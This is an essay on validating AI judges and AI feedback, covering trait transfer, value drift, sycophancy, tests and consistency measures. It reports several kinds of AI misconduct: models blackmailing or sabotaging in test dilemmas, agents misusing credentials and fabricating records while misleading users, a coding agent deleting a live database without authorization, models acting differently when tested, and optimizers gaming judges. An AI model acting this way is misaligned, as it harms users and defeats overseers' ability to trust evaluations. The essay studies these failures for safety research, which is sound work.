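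The effects were small. In the 17 cells, the odds of one animal's name against the other's differed by 2% to 18% between the two students. The students' answers when asked to choose rarely changed.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. These judges scored lists that contained none of those words. In six of 12 cells, the student's description of its own manner had shifted by the end of training, four times towards the judge's preference and twice away from it. The largest change in the students' implied choices was about one percentage point. The results establish that the channel exists, but they do not show how much would pass through it in a full-scale training run, because the models were very small and trained for 80 steps.

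Using a different model as the judge seems to offer some protection. Kim and Choi found no transfer in any of the 46 cells where the judge came from the other model family. They also found none with larger judges, even from the student's own family. The trait still affected these judges' scores, but it led them to prefer different lists, which happened not to pass the trait to the student. Effects this small could have gone undetected, but across all cells the effect was clearly larger when the judge and student were the same model. Developers have the most reason to worry when they have a model graded by itself or a close copy.

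Comparing the judge's labels with human choices probably wouldn't expose a trait like this. People have no reason to prefer one list of numbers to another, so we can't use their choices to tell a neutral judge from one that favors elephants. With ordinary answers, the trait would be noticeable only if it changed enough verdicts, and in these experiments it accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect on training.

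Suppose a judge's bias toward related models flips 2% of its verdicts, all of them close calls on which human raters are evenly split. About half of the flips will create agreement with the rater and half will remove it, so the agreement rate will stay about the same. Even if the rate fell by a full point, few validation studies could detect the change. Bai and colleagues validated their judge on 438 pairs, and with that many pairs, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of nearly four points either way.

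Kim and Choi instead suggest testing the judge before training the student. A developer names a disposition, such as harshness, and instructs one copy of the judge to value it and another to value its opposite. The developer then checks whether the difference between the two copies' scores would push the student toward the disposition or its opposite. The test can find only traits that someone thinks to name.

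### Do human raters share errors too?

Defenders of AI feedback can reply that human raters aren't independent either. Raters who lack the same knowledge tend to make the same mistakes. They also share errors with the models they grade, because those models learned from human writing and then from human preferences. Wen and colleagues' disputed finding that people approved more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained with RLHF fits this explanation.

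People's errors may still be more varied than those of AI models. On five of the six datasets where Rao and Callison-Burch had several raters per item, the AI judges agreed with one another more closely than a typical human rater agreed with the other raters. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett's finding that different language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than different people's do. Disagreement among human raters is partly due to carelessness, but careless mistakes tend to cancel out when a developer averages several raters, while averaging AI judges doesn't remove the mistakes they all share.

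Human and AI judges both lose their independence from a model that trains on their verdicts. Reinforcement learning favours the answers a judge scores highly, including wrong ones it fails to catch, so the model's remaining errors are increasingly those the judge misses. Even a judge from another company or a careful panel of physicians will gradually lose the independence that made it a good choice if a developer optimizes against its scores for long enough.

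## Is human judgment the only outside check on value drift?

If a model trained on a judge's verdicts later serves as a judge itself, it can pass on the errors that its own judge missed. Critics of AI feedback worry that over many generations this would cause *value drift*, a gradual movement of what training rewards away from what people would endorse. Their argument has four premises:

1. Models trained on AI feedback go on to judge the next models.
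2. Small deviations in what the judges favour can add up from one generation to the next.
3. Only a signal from outside this loop can reveal the deviations.
4. Human judgment is the only such signal.

If all of this is true, a developer who stops collecting human judgments has no way to notice drift. That would matter even if the AI judge were more accurate than human raters on most questions.

Several recent works defend parts of the argument. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when one model grades another and a third grades the grading, the verdicts can become more consistent with each other while moving away from human judgment. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, add that models and their evaluators may adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stagnates or declines. Both works also allow for checks based on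 the task itself, so neither makes human judgment the only remedy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, go furthest, calling human judgment "an ineliminable structural requirement", but they mean that people must set and revise the goals, and they would let machines do much of the checking.

### Do small deviations add up?

Developers already use models to help train other models, and this doesn't always make values worse. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested Claude on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. To reduce this misbehaviour, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem, then rewrite the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution. Versions of Sonnet 4 trained on these conversations misbehaved about 1% of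 the time, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. The model helped correct versions of itself, but it used a standard that people had approved.

Values can also pass between models without anyone intending it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked four small open models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at regular points during training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on example answers set most of the models' positions, and did so quickly. When a small Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and it reached about that level in the first tenth of training. When the same model learned from another dataset, Alpaca, it became more supportive of immigration instead. Bhatia and colleagues think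 the WildChat models probably picked up GPT-3.5's habit of answering neutrally. (Traits can also pass through a judge's scores alone, though the known effects are small.)

Preference training, which came after fine-tuning, usually changed the models' positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express much the same values. Still, the share of neutral answers on three topics fell by 5 to 24 points, depending on the training method. These results suggest that validating an AI judge on preference pairs can miss much of the value drift. If another model wrote the fine-tuning examples, the model being trained may have picked up that model's values before the judge is used.

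Neither experiment followed values through several generations. Li and colleagues review the closest evidence, which is about text quality. Language models trained on the output of earlier models can get worse with each generation. In one experiment, runs that kept 10% of the original data had better results, but they also trained for longer. In others, errors stayed within limits when researchers kept all the original data and added the models' output to it.

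How much deviations in values add up depends on their direction. Over 25 generations, steps of one unit in the same direction add up to 25 units, while steps of one unit in random directions along a line typically add up to only about five. Different AI judges share many errors, so at least some of their deviations probably point the same way. But developers can start each generation from a newly pre-trained model, which has learned from a lot of human writing. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models fall back on what they learned in pre-training when later training leaves gaps. That would interrupt the accumulation, but it wouldn't guarantee good values, because the human writing includes science fiction about AIs that behave badly.

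### A simple model of drift

We can use a simple model to see how much human labels might help. Let $v_t$ measure how far the values of generation $t$ are from what people would endorse after careful thought, with 0 as a perfect match. AI feedback moves $v$ by $d$ in each generation. Human labels have weight $w$ in training, and they pull $v$ towards the raters' own bias, $\beta$:

$$v_{t+1} = (1-w)(v_t + d) + w\beta$$

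If $w = 0$, the values move by $d$ every generation and never stop. If $w$ is greater than 0, they settle at the point where $v_{t+1} = v_t$, which is

$$v^* = \beta + \frac{(1-w)\,d}{w}$$

The table shows what happens when $d = 1$, $\beta = 3$ and the first model has perfect values.

| Weight of human labels ($w$) | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | no limit |
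| 0.01 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 40.3 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |

Human labels limit drift, but they also introduce the raters' bias. For the first two generations, a developer who uses only AI feedback gets better values than one who uses only human labels. After the third generation, the order reverses. A very small share of human labels doesn't help much for a long time. With a share of $w = 0.01$, drift still has a limit, but it is 102 units away.

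If AI feedback pushes against the raters' bias, a mixture of the two can be better than either alone. With $d = -1$ and $w = 0.25$, the values settle at exactly 0. But a developer would be lucky to hit that point, and AI judges that learned from human preferences are more likely to push in the same direction as the raters.

This illustration uses invented numbers, puts all values on one scale, and assumes that AI feedback pushes equally hard in every generation. It leaves out fresh pre-training and the way optimization can turn raters' slight preference for flattery into a strong one in the model. It also assumes that the human bias is fixed and that developers have no chance to notice the drift and step in.

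The equation would be the same if the labels came from a source other than people. A set of tests or a written constitution could also limit drift, with its own bias in place of $\beta$. So the model supports having a check outside the loop, but it doesn't show that the check has to be human.

### Can drift be visible from inside the loop?

Li and colleagues defend the need for an outside signal with a short proof. If two runs of an AI system leave identical internal records, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they read the same record. Their example is a reference in a paper's bibliography. An invented reference can look just like a real one, and rereading the paper won't tell them apart, so someone has to search the literature.

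The same could happen with values. Suppose a judge has gradually come to mistake flattery for kindness. Its records may show high kindness scores for both kind and flattering answers, and a second judge with the same confusion would approve those scores.

The proof rules out a monitor that is right in every possible case, but a developer can still notice some drift from inside, because a judge can contradict itself. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, give an example in which a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this answer against a rule on regulated advice, but found none when it checked the answer against OpenAI's whole Model Spec, the company's rulebook for its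 models, which includes that rule. A developer can discover without asking a human rater that these verdicts can't both be right, but the contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong.

A developer can also keep an old judge and compare its verdicts with the new one's. If they differ, something has changed, but the new judge may simply be better. The old judge is not a fixed standard either. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with the people whose policy it is supposed to apply, because users start behaving differently or the policy changes.

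People can therefore detect some changes from inside, so the premise about outside signals is much more plausible if it means only that nobody can tell from inside whether a change was for the worse.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Human ratings had supported the release, but some human testers had raised doubts. OpenAI later said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the effects and began withdrawing the update the next day.

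OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The post doesn't say whether that signal came from people or from AI judges.

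Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who know the Model Spec well and spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI had to weigh a few subjective remarks against good results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

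In terms of the simple model, OpenAI gave more weight to human labels with a known bias, and its AI model moved towards that bias. This wasn't a case of AI judges drifting on their own. It is evidence against using preference scores as the check on values, because users' preferences helped cause the problem and then failed to reveal it before launch.

It is also some evidence for the value of another kind of human judgment, that of the expert testers. They knew what the model was supposed to be like, spent more time with it than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating takes, and could describe what bothered them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns, even when A/B tests look good.

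But this is one case, which the company described in hindsight. We don't know how often testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem. VentureBeat also describes widespread reports from ordinary users, once the model was public, that it had become too flattering, a problem that OpenAI had not detected from user ratings.

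### Tests, harms, interpretability and constitutions

Tests can check many facts without human raters, and they can also check values once someone has decided what counts as bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether agents circumvent restrictions, mislead users about obstacles or exceed their permissions. OpenAI also has AI agents vary the tasks and search for new failures. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. No human rater needs to watch each attempt, but people decided that using someone else's credentials without permission is wrong.

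Even when people agree on the values, tests have limits because a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about the test itself respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. So the test was useful for comparing models but unreliable for predicting how often they would misbehave.

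Measured harms avoid that problem because they happen outside the test. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent made by Replit, a software company, that deleted a live database without authorization. We don't need a panel of raters to recognize this as a failure, but it was a failure only because the owners wanted to keep the database. People may disagree about whether subtler effects are harmful. If a model becomes more neutral about immigration, we can measure the change, but some people will see it as an improvement and others as a loss. Measuring harms also can't prevent the first ones, and rare harms may take a long time to appear.

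Interpretability researchers look inside a model for the causes of its behaviour, so they could notice a change that its answers don't reveal. This is becoming more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes the written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Interpretability can also fix problems with other checks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which had undermined an alignment evaluation.

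What a model represents is a factual question, and researchers may be able to automate much of the work of answering it. But suppose they discover that a model gives comforting answers because it predicts that the user is fragile. Even with that explanation, they still need to decide whether the behaviour is considerate or condescending.

A written constitution seems better suited to values, because it lists them. Anthropic says *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on its vision for Claude. The text also doesn't change just because one model trains another. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced blackmail in their test from 65% to 19%. The constitution doesn't directly mention the situations in the test, so the models had applied its principles to new situations. In a separate experiment,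 the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Lindsey is less optimistic about alignment training in general. He writes that it often generalizes poorly, and that many attempts to shape Claude's character have affected its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations. The two positions are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some methods generalize much better than others. They noticed that even models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. A developer therefore can't assume that a model has the values in the text it learned from, and has to check the model's behaviour against the text.

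An AI judge can change how it interprets a text even when the wording stays the same. Liao and colleagues found that when judges reached different verdicts on a rule alone and on a longer list containing it, they were nearly always more lenient with the list. Every model they tested also became less consistent as the list grew. Asking for structured reasoning didn't reliably help. Training the judge and clarifying the rules did help, but someone has to decide what the clearer rules should mean.

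People also revise the constitution. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it will update the public constitution to match the most recent version used in training. Such revisions are acceptable, but a check against the latest version would show only whether the model follows the company's current wishes, not whether those wishes had drifted.

All four alternatives can show that a model has departed from a standard, often without a human rater, so the premise that human judgment is the only outside signal is false as stated. But they can't determine what the standard should be or how it applies to unforeseen cases. Li and colleagues make a similar division, assigning routine checks to machines and leaving the choice of goals to people. They consider only AI systems meant to serve human purposes, and part of their conclusion follows from that. They also leave open which people should have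 this authority and whether those people's standards are legitimate.

Having authority also doesn't make someone good at checking. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. A person who reviews every verdict of an accurate AI judge may therefore introduce more mistakes than they remove.

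### Human standards also move

In the simple model, the raters' bias is constant. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether scientists' standards change over time. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in their own fields twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same both times, though nobody had told them it would be.

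The second time, they rated the unchanged idea 0.44 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.12$, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so it is only weak evidence that the group became more generous. The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is much stronger. The intraclass correlation between people's first and second ratings was only 0.59, and one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. The importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed fairly stable.

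Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI judge to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for how ratings of the unchanged idea had shifted. They conclude that the system had matched human standards at one point in time.

The result is suggestive, but the adjustment is noisy. The published figures imply that its margin of error is a little over half a point, so there could still be a modest real gain. Room for improvement was also limited, because on average nearly three of the six AI-generated ideas were the same in both rounds.

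Averaging many ratings evens out random inconsistency but not a shared change in standards. Such a change isn't always a mistake, since the scientists may have read something that made the idea look more promising. If people change their minds for good reasons, a judge that still matches their old ratings is out of date. If they change because they have got used to AI-written text, the ratings meant to check the models are drifting along with them. We can't tell which has happened from the ratings alone.

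### A check stops working when it becomes a target

A *held-out human check* is a set of human judgments that developers keep out of training and use only to audit the results. It gives useful evidence because the model hasn't been trained to pass it. Once a developer trains on the check, a good result may mean the model has improved, or only that it has learned to pass the check.

Suppose 20 of 100 trained models have drifted, and a human audit catches 18 of them. Of the 82 models that pass, only two have drifted. The developer then retrains the 18 failures against the audit until they pass. If half improve and the other half only learn to satisfy the auditors, all 100 models pass and 11 of them have drifted. The audit can't find those 11, even though the auditors are as careful as before.

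Kutasov and colleagues saw something similar with an automated test. They trained Claude on thousands of scenarios resembling the test's dilemmas, which in the best versions cut misbehaviour on the test from 22% to between 1% and 3%. But this didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on conversations about users' ethical problems, which look different from the test, improved test results by the same amount with one twenty-eighth of the data, and gave better results in the audits. The automated audits revealed the failure because they were separate from training, so a check doesn't have to be human to catch this kind of problem.

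*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying phrasing the judge rewarded, without becoming more precise. The judge had also been tuned to match human judgments on ten cases, and it came to fit those cases rather than human judgment in general. Human labels, like any others, lose their value as a check when a system is tuned to match them. Christiano (2026), who helped invent RLHF, warns of a more serious version of this problem in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, in which models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

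Developers also use checks to choose between models, so keeping the labels out of the training data isn't quite enough. Suppose 20 versions of a model would each satisfy human auditors 80% of the time, and the developer audits each version on 200 answers. The top-scoring version will score about 85% by luck alone. If the developer releases that version and repeats the process next year, the check gradually becomes a training target, even though no model learns from its labels directly.

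Developers can replace the items, but that makes it harder to compare results over time. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items whose human labels never change. If the scores change, the judge must have changed. However, the fixed labels can't reveal a change in human standards, and they become a weaker check if developers keep adjusting the judge to match them.

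*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system that renews its labels instead. A person and an AI judge label each sampled conversation separately. If they disagree, another reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then makes the final decision. If they agree, their shared label becomes final, so a mistake they both make can enter the new reference set without further review. Sending some of the agreed cases to an independent reviewer would catch some of these mistakes. Developers could also have people relabel a few old items without seeing the earlier labels, as the Duke researchers did with the unchanged idea, to help tell whether the judge or the people had drifted.

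## What could AI feedback be validated against instead of raw preferences?

Human judgments kept out of training can still serve as a check on AI feedback, but they can be wrong. If raters miss an error and an AI judge catches it, the judge scores lower for disagreeing with them. Developers can avoid this by validating the judge against a more reliable standard than raw preferences. The main candidates remove different errors, but all of them still need some human judgment.

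| Standard | Rater error it removes | Where it stops | Human judgment it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable answers | Rewarding style over correctness | Questions with no checkable answer | Choosing the questions and writing the tests |
| Adjudicated expert labels | Missing knowledge and individual slips | Mistakes that experts share, disputes about values | Almost all of it |
| Human judgment aided by AI or written criteria | Overlooked details and shifting standards | Flaws in the AI's help that people don't notice | Deciding what matters |
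| Measured outcomes for users | Mistaking a pleasing answer for a useful one | Slow, rare or disputed effects | Deciding which outcomes are good |
| The judge's own consistency | Reliance on noisy human labels | Mistakes that the judge makes every time | Deciding whether its standard is right |

### Verifiable answers

AI feedback can be validated against known results for mathematics problems and test results for programs, neither of which depends on how well an answer reads. Researchers count how often the AI judge picks a correct answer over an incorrect one, as Frick and colleagues did.

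Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges against both human votes and correct answers. The votes came from MT-Bench, and the correct answers from JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with labels for objective correctness. Four of the judges show how much the reference matters (the figures leave out ties):

| Judge | Agrees with human votes | Agrees with correctness labels |
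|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 83% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% |

All 21 judges scored between 79% and 85% on the votes, but between 64.5% and 96.4% on correctness. Noise in the votes may explain part of the narrow range. If some votes are close to coin flips, no judge can predict them, so good judges end up with similar scores. The two benchmarks also contain different questions. Even so, a developer who relied on the votes would have had no reason to prefer MiniMax M2.7 to Llama 3.3, although MiniMax scored 20 points higher on correctness.

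An automatic check can be too literal. *GroundEval* (2026) describes a security benchmark in which models given looser instructions still identified the right incident, victim and method, but failed because they left out fields that the scoring program expected. The missing fields matter if another program has to read the output, but the failing score is wrong if the aim is to find out whether the model understood the incident.

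The larger limitation is that benchmarks with answer keys cover only some of what an AI judge has to evaluate. A judge that can spot a wrong proof may not detect that a sympathetic reply endorses a one-sided story, and no answer key exists for checking that. People also choose which questions go into the benchmark, so a perfect score shows only that the judge is accurate on the kinds of question they thought to include.

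### Adjudicated expert labels

Experts can create an answer key where none exists. In *adjudication*, two experts label each item separately, and a third settles their disagreements, ideally after reading both experts' reasons.

If each expert is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final labels are as accurate as a majority vote among three experts, but the third expert reviews only the 18% of items on which the first two disagree. The first two agree on the wrong answer for 1% of the items, and the third expert never reviews these. That share would be much larger if both experts had learned the same outdated advice.

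Adjudication works differently when raters disagree about standards. Two of the psychiatrists described earlier disagreed about whether an answer must remind users that they are talking to an AI. An adjudicator could have chosen a rule and had everyone follow it. The labels would then have been more consistent, and an AI judge could have learned the rule. But choosing the rule would have been a policy decision, and it wouldn't have shown that the psychiatrist who disagreed with it was wrong.

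Experts also struggle if the question is too broad. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that people are bad at reducing a long answer to a single number. It cites Shankar and colleagues (2024) on *criteria drift*, in which people refine their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the answers they see. An expert may therefore judge the hundredth answer by a different standard from the first.

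One remedy is to ask smaller questions. In their fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues collected reference labels for single sentences instead of whole answers because good labels were easier to get that way. But accurate sentences may still make a poor answer, for instance by leaving out a warning a patient needed.

### Human judgment aided by AI

Developers can keep human raters and help them notice more, for example by giving them a critique of the answer, a list of evidence or a set of written criteria. But raters may adopt the AI's judgment, and then their agreement with the AI judge isn't evidence that the judge is right.

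Jain and colleagues measured this danger by giving different groups of raters different parts of their AI fact-checker's output. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

| What raters saw | Raters right when the AI's verdict was right | Raters right when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
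| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Showing raters everything helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing two complete arguments for opposite verdicts didn't mislead raters, but it didn't help them either.

These effects changed as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool, unaided raters assessed 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced it. Help that worked for beginners can therefore make the same people less accurate later, so developers need to keep testing it.

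*Show me the evidence* (2026) also found that explanations pointing to the relevant evidence didn't make people rely too much on wrong advice in fact-checking. But it warns that someone could mislead people by selecting evidence or quoting it out of context. An AI could do this unintentionally. If it overlooks the source that refutes a claim, raters who see only the evidence it selected may miss that source too.

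In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) argues that people should state what matters before they see the AI's verdict. She criticizes the common practice of having a person review an AI judge's scores and correct the wrong ones. People who see a verdict first tend to stay close to it, an effect called *anchoring*, and under time pressure they may approve whatever they see. If developers then use the corrections to improve the judge, they feed its own verdicts back into it as if they were human judgments. But she doesn't want experts to work without help either, because scoring long answers is tiring and produces inconsistent labels.

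Dietz's prototype divides the work between the expert and the AI differently. The expert reads answers from several anonymous systems in random order and highlights or notes down the important points. In her example, about the avocado trade in Mexico, the expert notes that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime. The AI rewrites the note as a clear question, which the expert can edit. Dietz calls each point a *nugget*, and the expert marks it as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The AI then looks for every nugget in every system's answers and shows the passages it found, so the expert can see whether the nugget's wording is too narrow or too broad.

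With this method, an answer earns credit for what it contains, so a fluent answer with nothing in it scores badly. When two people dispute a score, they can trace it to a particular nugget and passage. But the experts decide what matters after reading AI-written answers, so they may never think of a point that all the answers omit. They also check the final ranking against their own impression of the systems, and they can adjust the weights. If that impression depends on style, these adjustments can bring the raters' tastes back into the scores. Dietz describes a tool, not an experiment, so it remains to be shown that her method gives better labels than the alternatives.

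Criteria written by experts can serve the same purpose without a special tool. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, notes that health researchers already have AI judges score answers against such criteria. This saves scarce experts time, since they write the criteria once and don't have to read every answer. They still need to check some of the judge's scores, because a judge can misapply a good criterion.

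### Measured outcomes for users

An answer can please its reader without helping them, so developers could validate AI feedback against what happens afterwards, such as whether the program stopped crashing, whether the customer had to come back with the same problem, or whether the student passed the next test without help. To validate an AI judge, they could randomly give users one of two models, then check whether the model that the judge rated higher produced better results.

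*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey about getting websites cited in AI-written search results, recommends always keeping an observable measure that doesn't depend on an AI judge, such as clicks. But clicks still depend on users' tastes. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic model were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer who measured success by return visits would have rewarded flattery. The outcome used for validation has to be something users would want on reflection, which again raises the question of who decides what is good for them.

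Outcomes are also so noisy that detecting small differences between models takes many users. If one model solves the problem for 60% of its users and another for 62%, a developer needs about 9,300 users per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many outcomes take months to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced both models. Outcomes are therefore better suited to occasionally testing a whole judging system than to validating its verdicts on individual answers.

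### The judge's own consistency

Researchers can also check an AI judge's verdicts for contradictions, which requires no reference labels. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* because they consider human labels too biased and inconsistent to be a gold standard. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders and may declare a tie, giving 19,500 verdicts. A run costs less than $7, whereas they estimate that having people do the same work would take 100 days and cost about $82,000.

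SAGE has two measures. *Intra-pair instability* is the share of the 15 pairs per question on which the two orders give conflicting verdicts:

$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\big[\,y_{ij} \ne -y_{ji}\,\big]$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the verdict when answer $i$ is shown first. It is 1 if the judge prefers $i$, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. *Weak total order violation* is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts per question that would have to change to give a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each verdict may stay the same when the two answers swap places, but no ranking fits all three.

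| | Instability, easy set | Instability, hard set | Verdicts to change, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.5 |

The answers in the easy set come from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all come from one model and so are closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 models, was inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. The version of GPT-5 in the results was inconsistent in 44%, although Feng and colleagues' summary says nearly a quarter for both models. Both models are now old. Some of the inconsistencies are minor, since a change from a slight preference to a tie counts the same as a complete reversal.

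The second measure adds little to the first. Gemini gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs, and each of those pairs needs at least one change, so they already account for 3.75 of its 4.1 changes. Nearly all of its inconsistency therefore came from the order of the answers rather than from circular preferences.

The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so that nobody could answer from memory. Two students with firm but opposite opinions would therefore count as inconsistent, even if each would choose the same answer in either order. Because the 33% combines disagreement between people with the effect of order, in unknown proportions, it isn't good evidence that people are no more consistent than AI judges. It does show that a single student's vote is an unreliable reference for close calls.

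If two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so inconsistency sets a minimum for a judge's error rate. Across the 13 models, the more consistent judges also tended to make fewer errors on two benchmarks with reference labels, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. But a consistent judge can still be wrong often. A rule that always prefers the longer answer would score perfectly on both of SAGE's measures, yet in tests by Frick and colleagues, such a rule picked the correct answer less than half the time.

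*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, from September 2026, reports a case of consistent but poor judging. Two small judges each scored 300 answers three times. Llama 3 8B gave an answer the same score all three times in 97.3% of cases, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. Llama was more consistent but less accurate when measured against the human scores, overrating answers by an average of 23 points out of 100, compared with 10 for Qwen. Because the judges were small and the answers came from GPT-2, a very old model, we can infer little about today's judges from these correlations.

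The study tested a weaker kind of consistency than SAGE does, so this result doesn't refute SAGE. Asking a judge the same question three times reveals only randomness, whereas swapping the order of the answers, which shouldn't matter, reveals a bias. In a preliminary test, Feng and colleagues also tried Llama 3 8B, the judge that looked so reliable when asked the same question repeatedly. Its verdicts conflicted on 76% of pairs when they swapped the answers, so their test would have rejected it. Norman and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 3 8B, whose verdicts were highly repeatable although it chose the answer in one position 69% of the time.

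A good consistency test can therefore reveal a bad judge, but passing it doesn't show that a judge is good. Developers can also make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once per question and then apply them to every pair, which reduced instability by 16%. But the judge wrote the criteria itself, so any bias in them would also have become more stable.

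*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, as its "gold-standard judge." The researchers train other judges on its verdicts, then measure how well those judges agree with it. This is a sensible way to study training, because the same standard applies at every stage. It would be circular as validation, since a judge could get a perfect score by copying every gpt-oss-120b verdict, including the mistakes.

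### Correcting many AI scores with a few trusted ones

Whichever standard developers choose, they will usually have few trusted labels and many AI scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that even when an AI judge agrees closely with the trusted labels, relying on its scores for everything else can put models in the wrong order.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers become the answer key. A weaker model gets the same 80 right plus five more, and a stronger model gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. Against this key, the weaker model scores 95 and the stronger one scores 85, because the key marks a model wrong whenever it gets a question right that the judge got wrong.

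| | Truly correct | Matches the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 85 | 95 |
| Stronger model | 95 | 85 |

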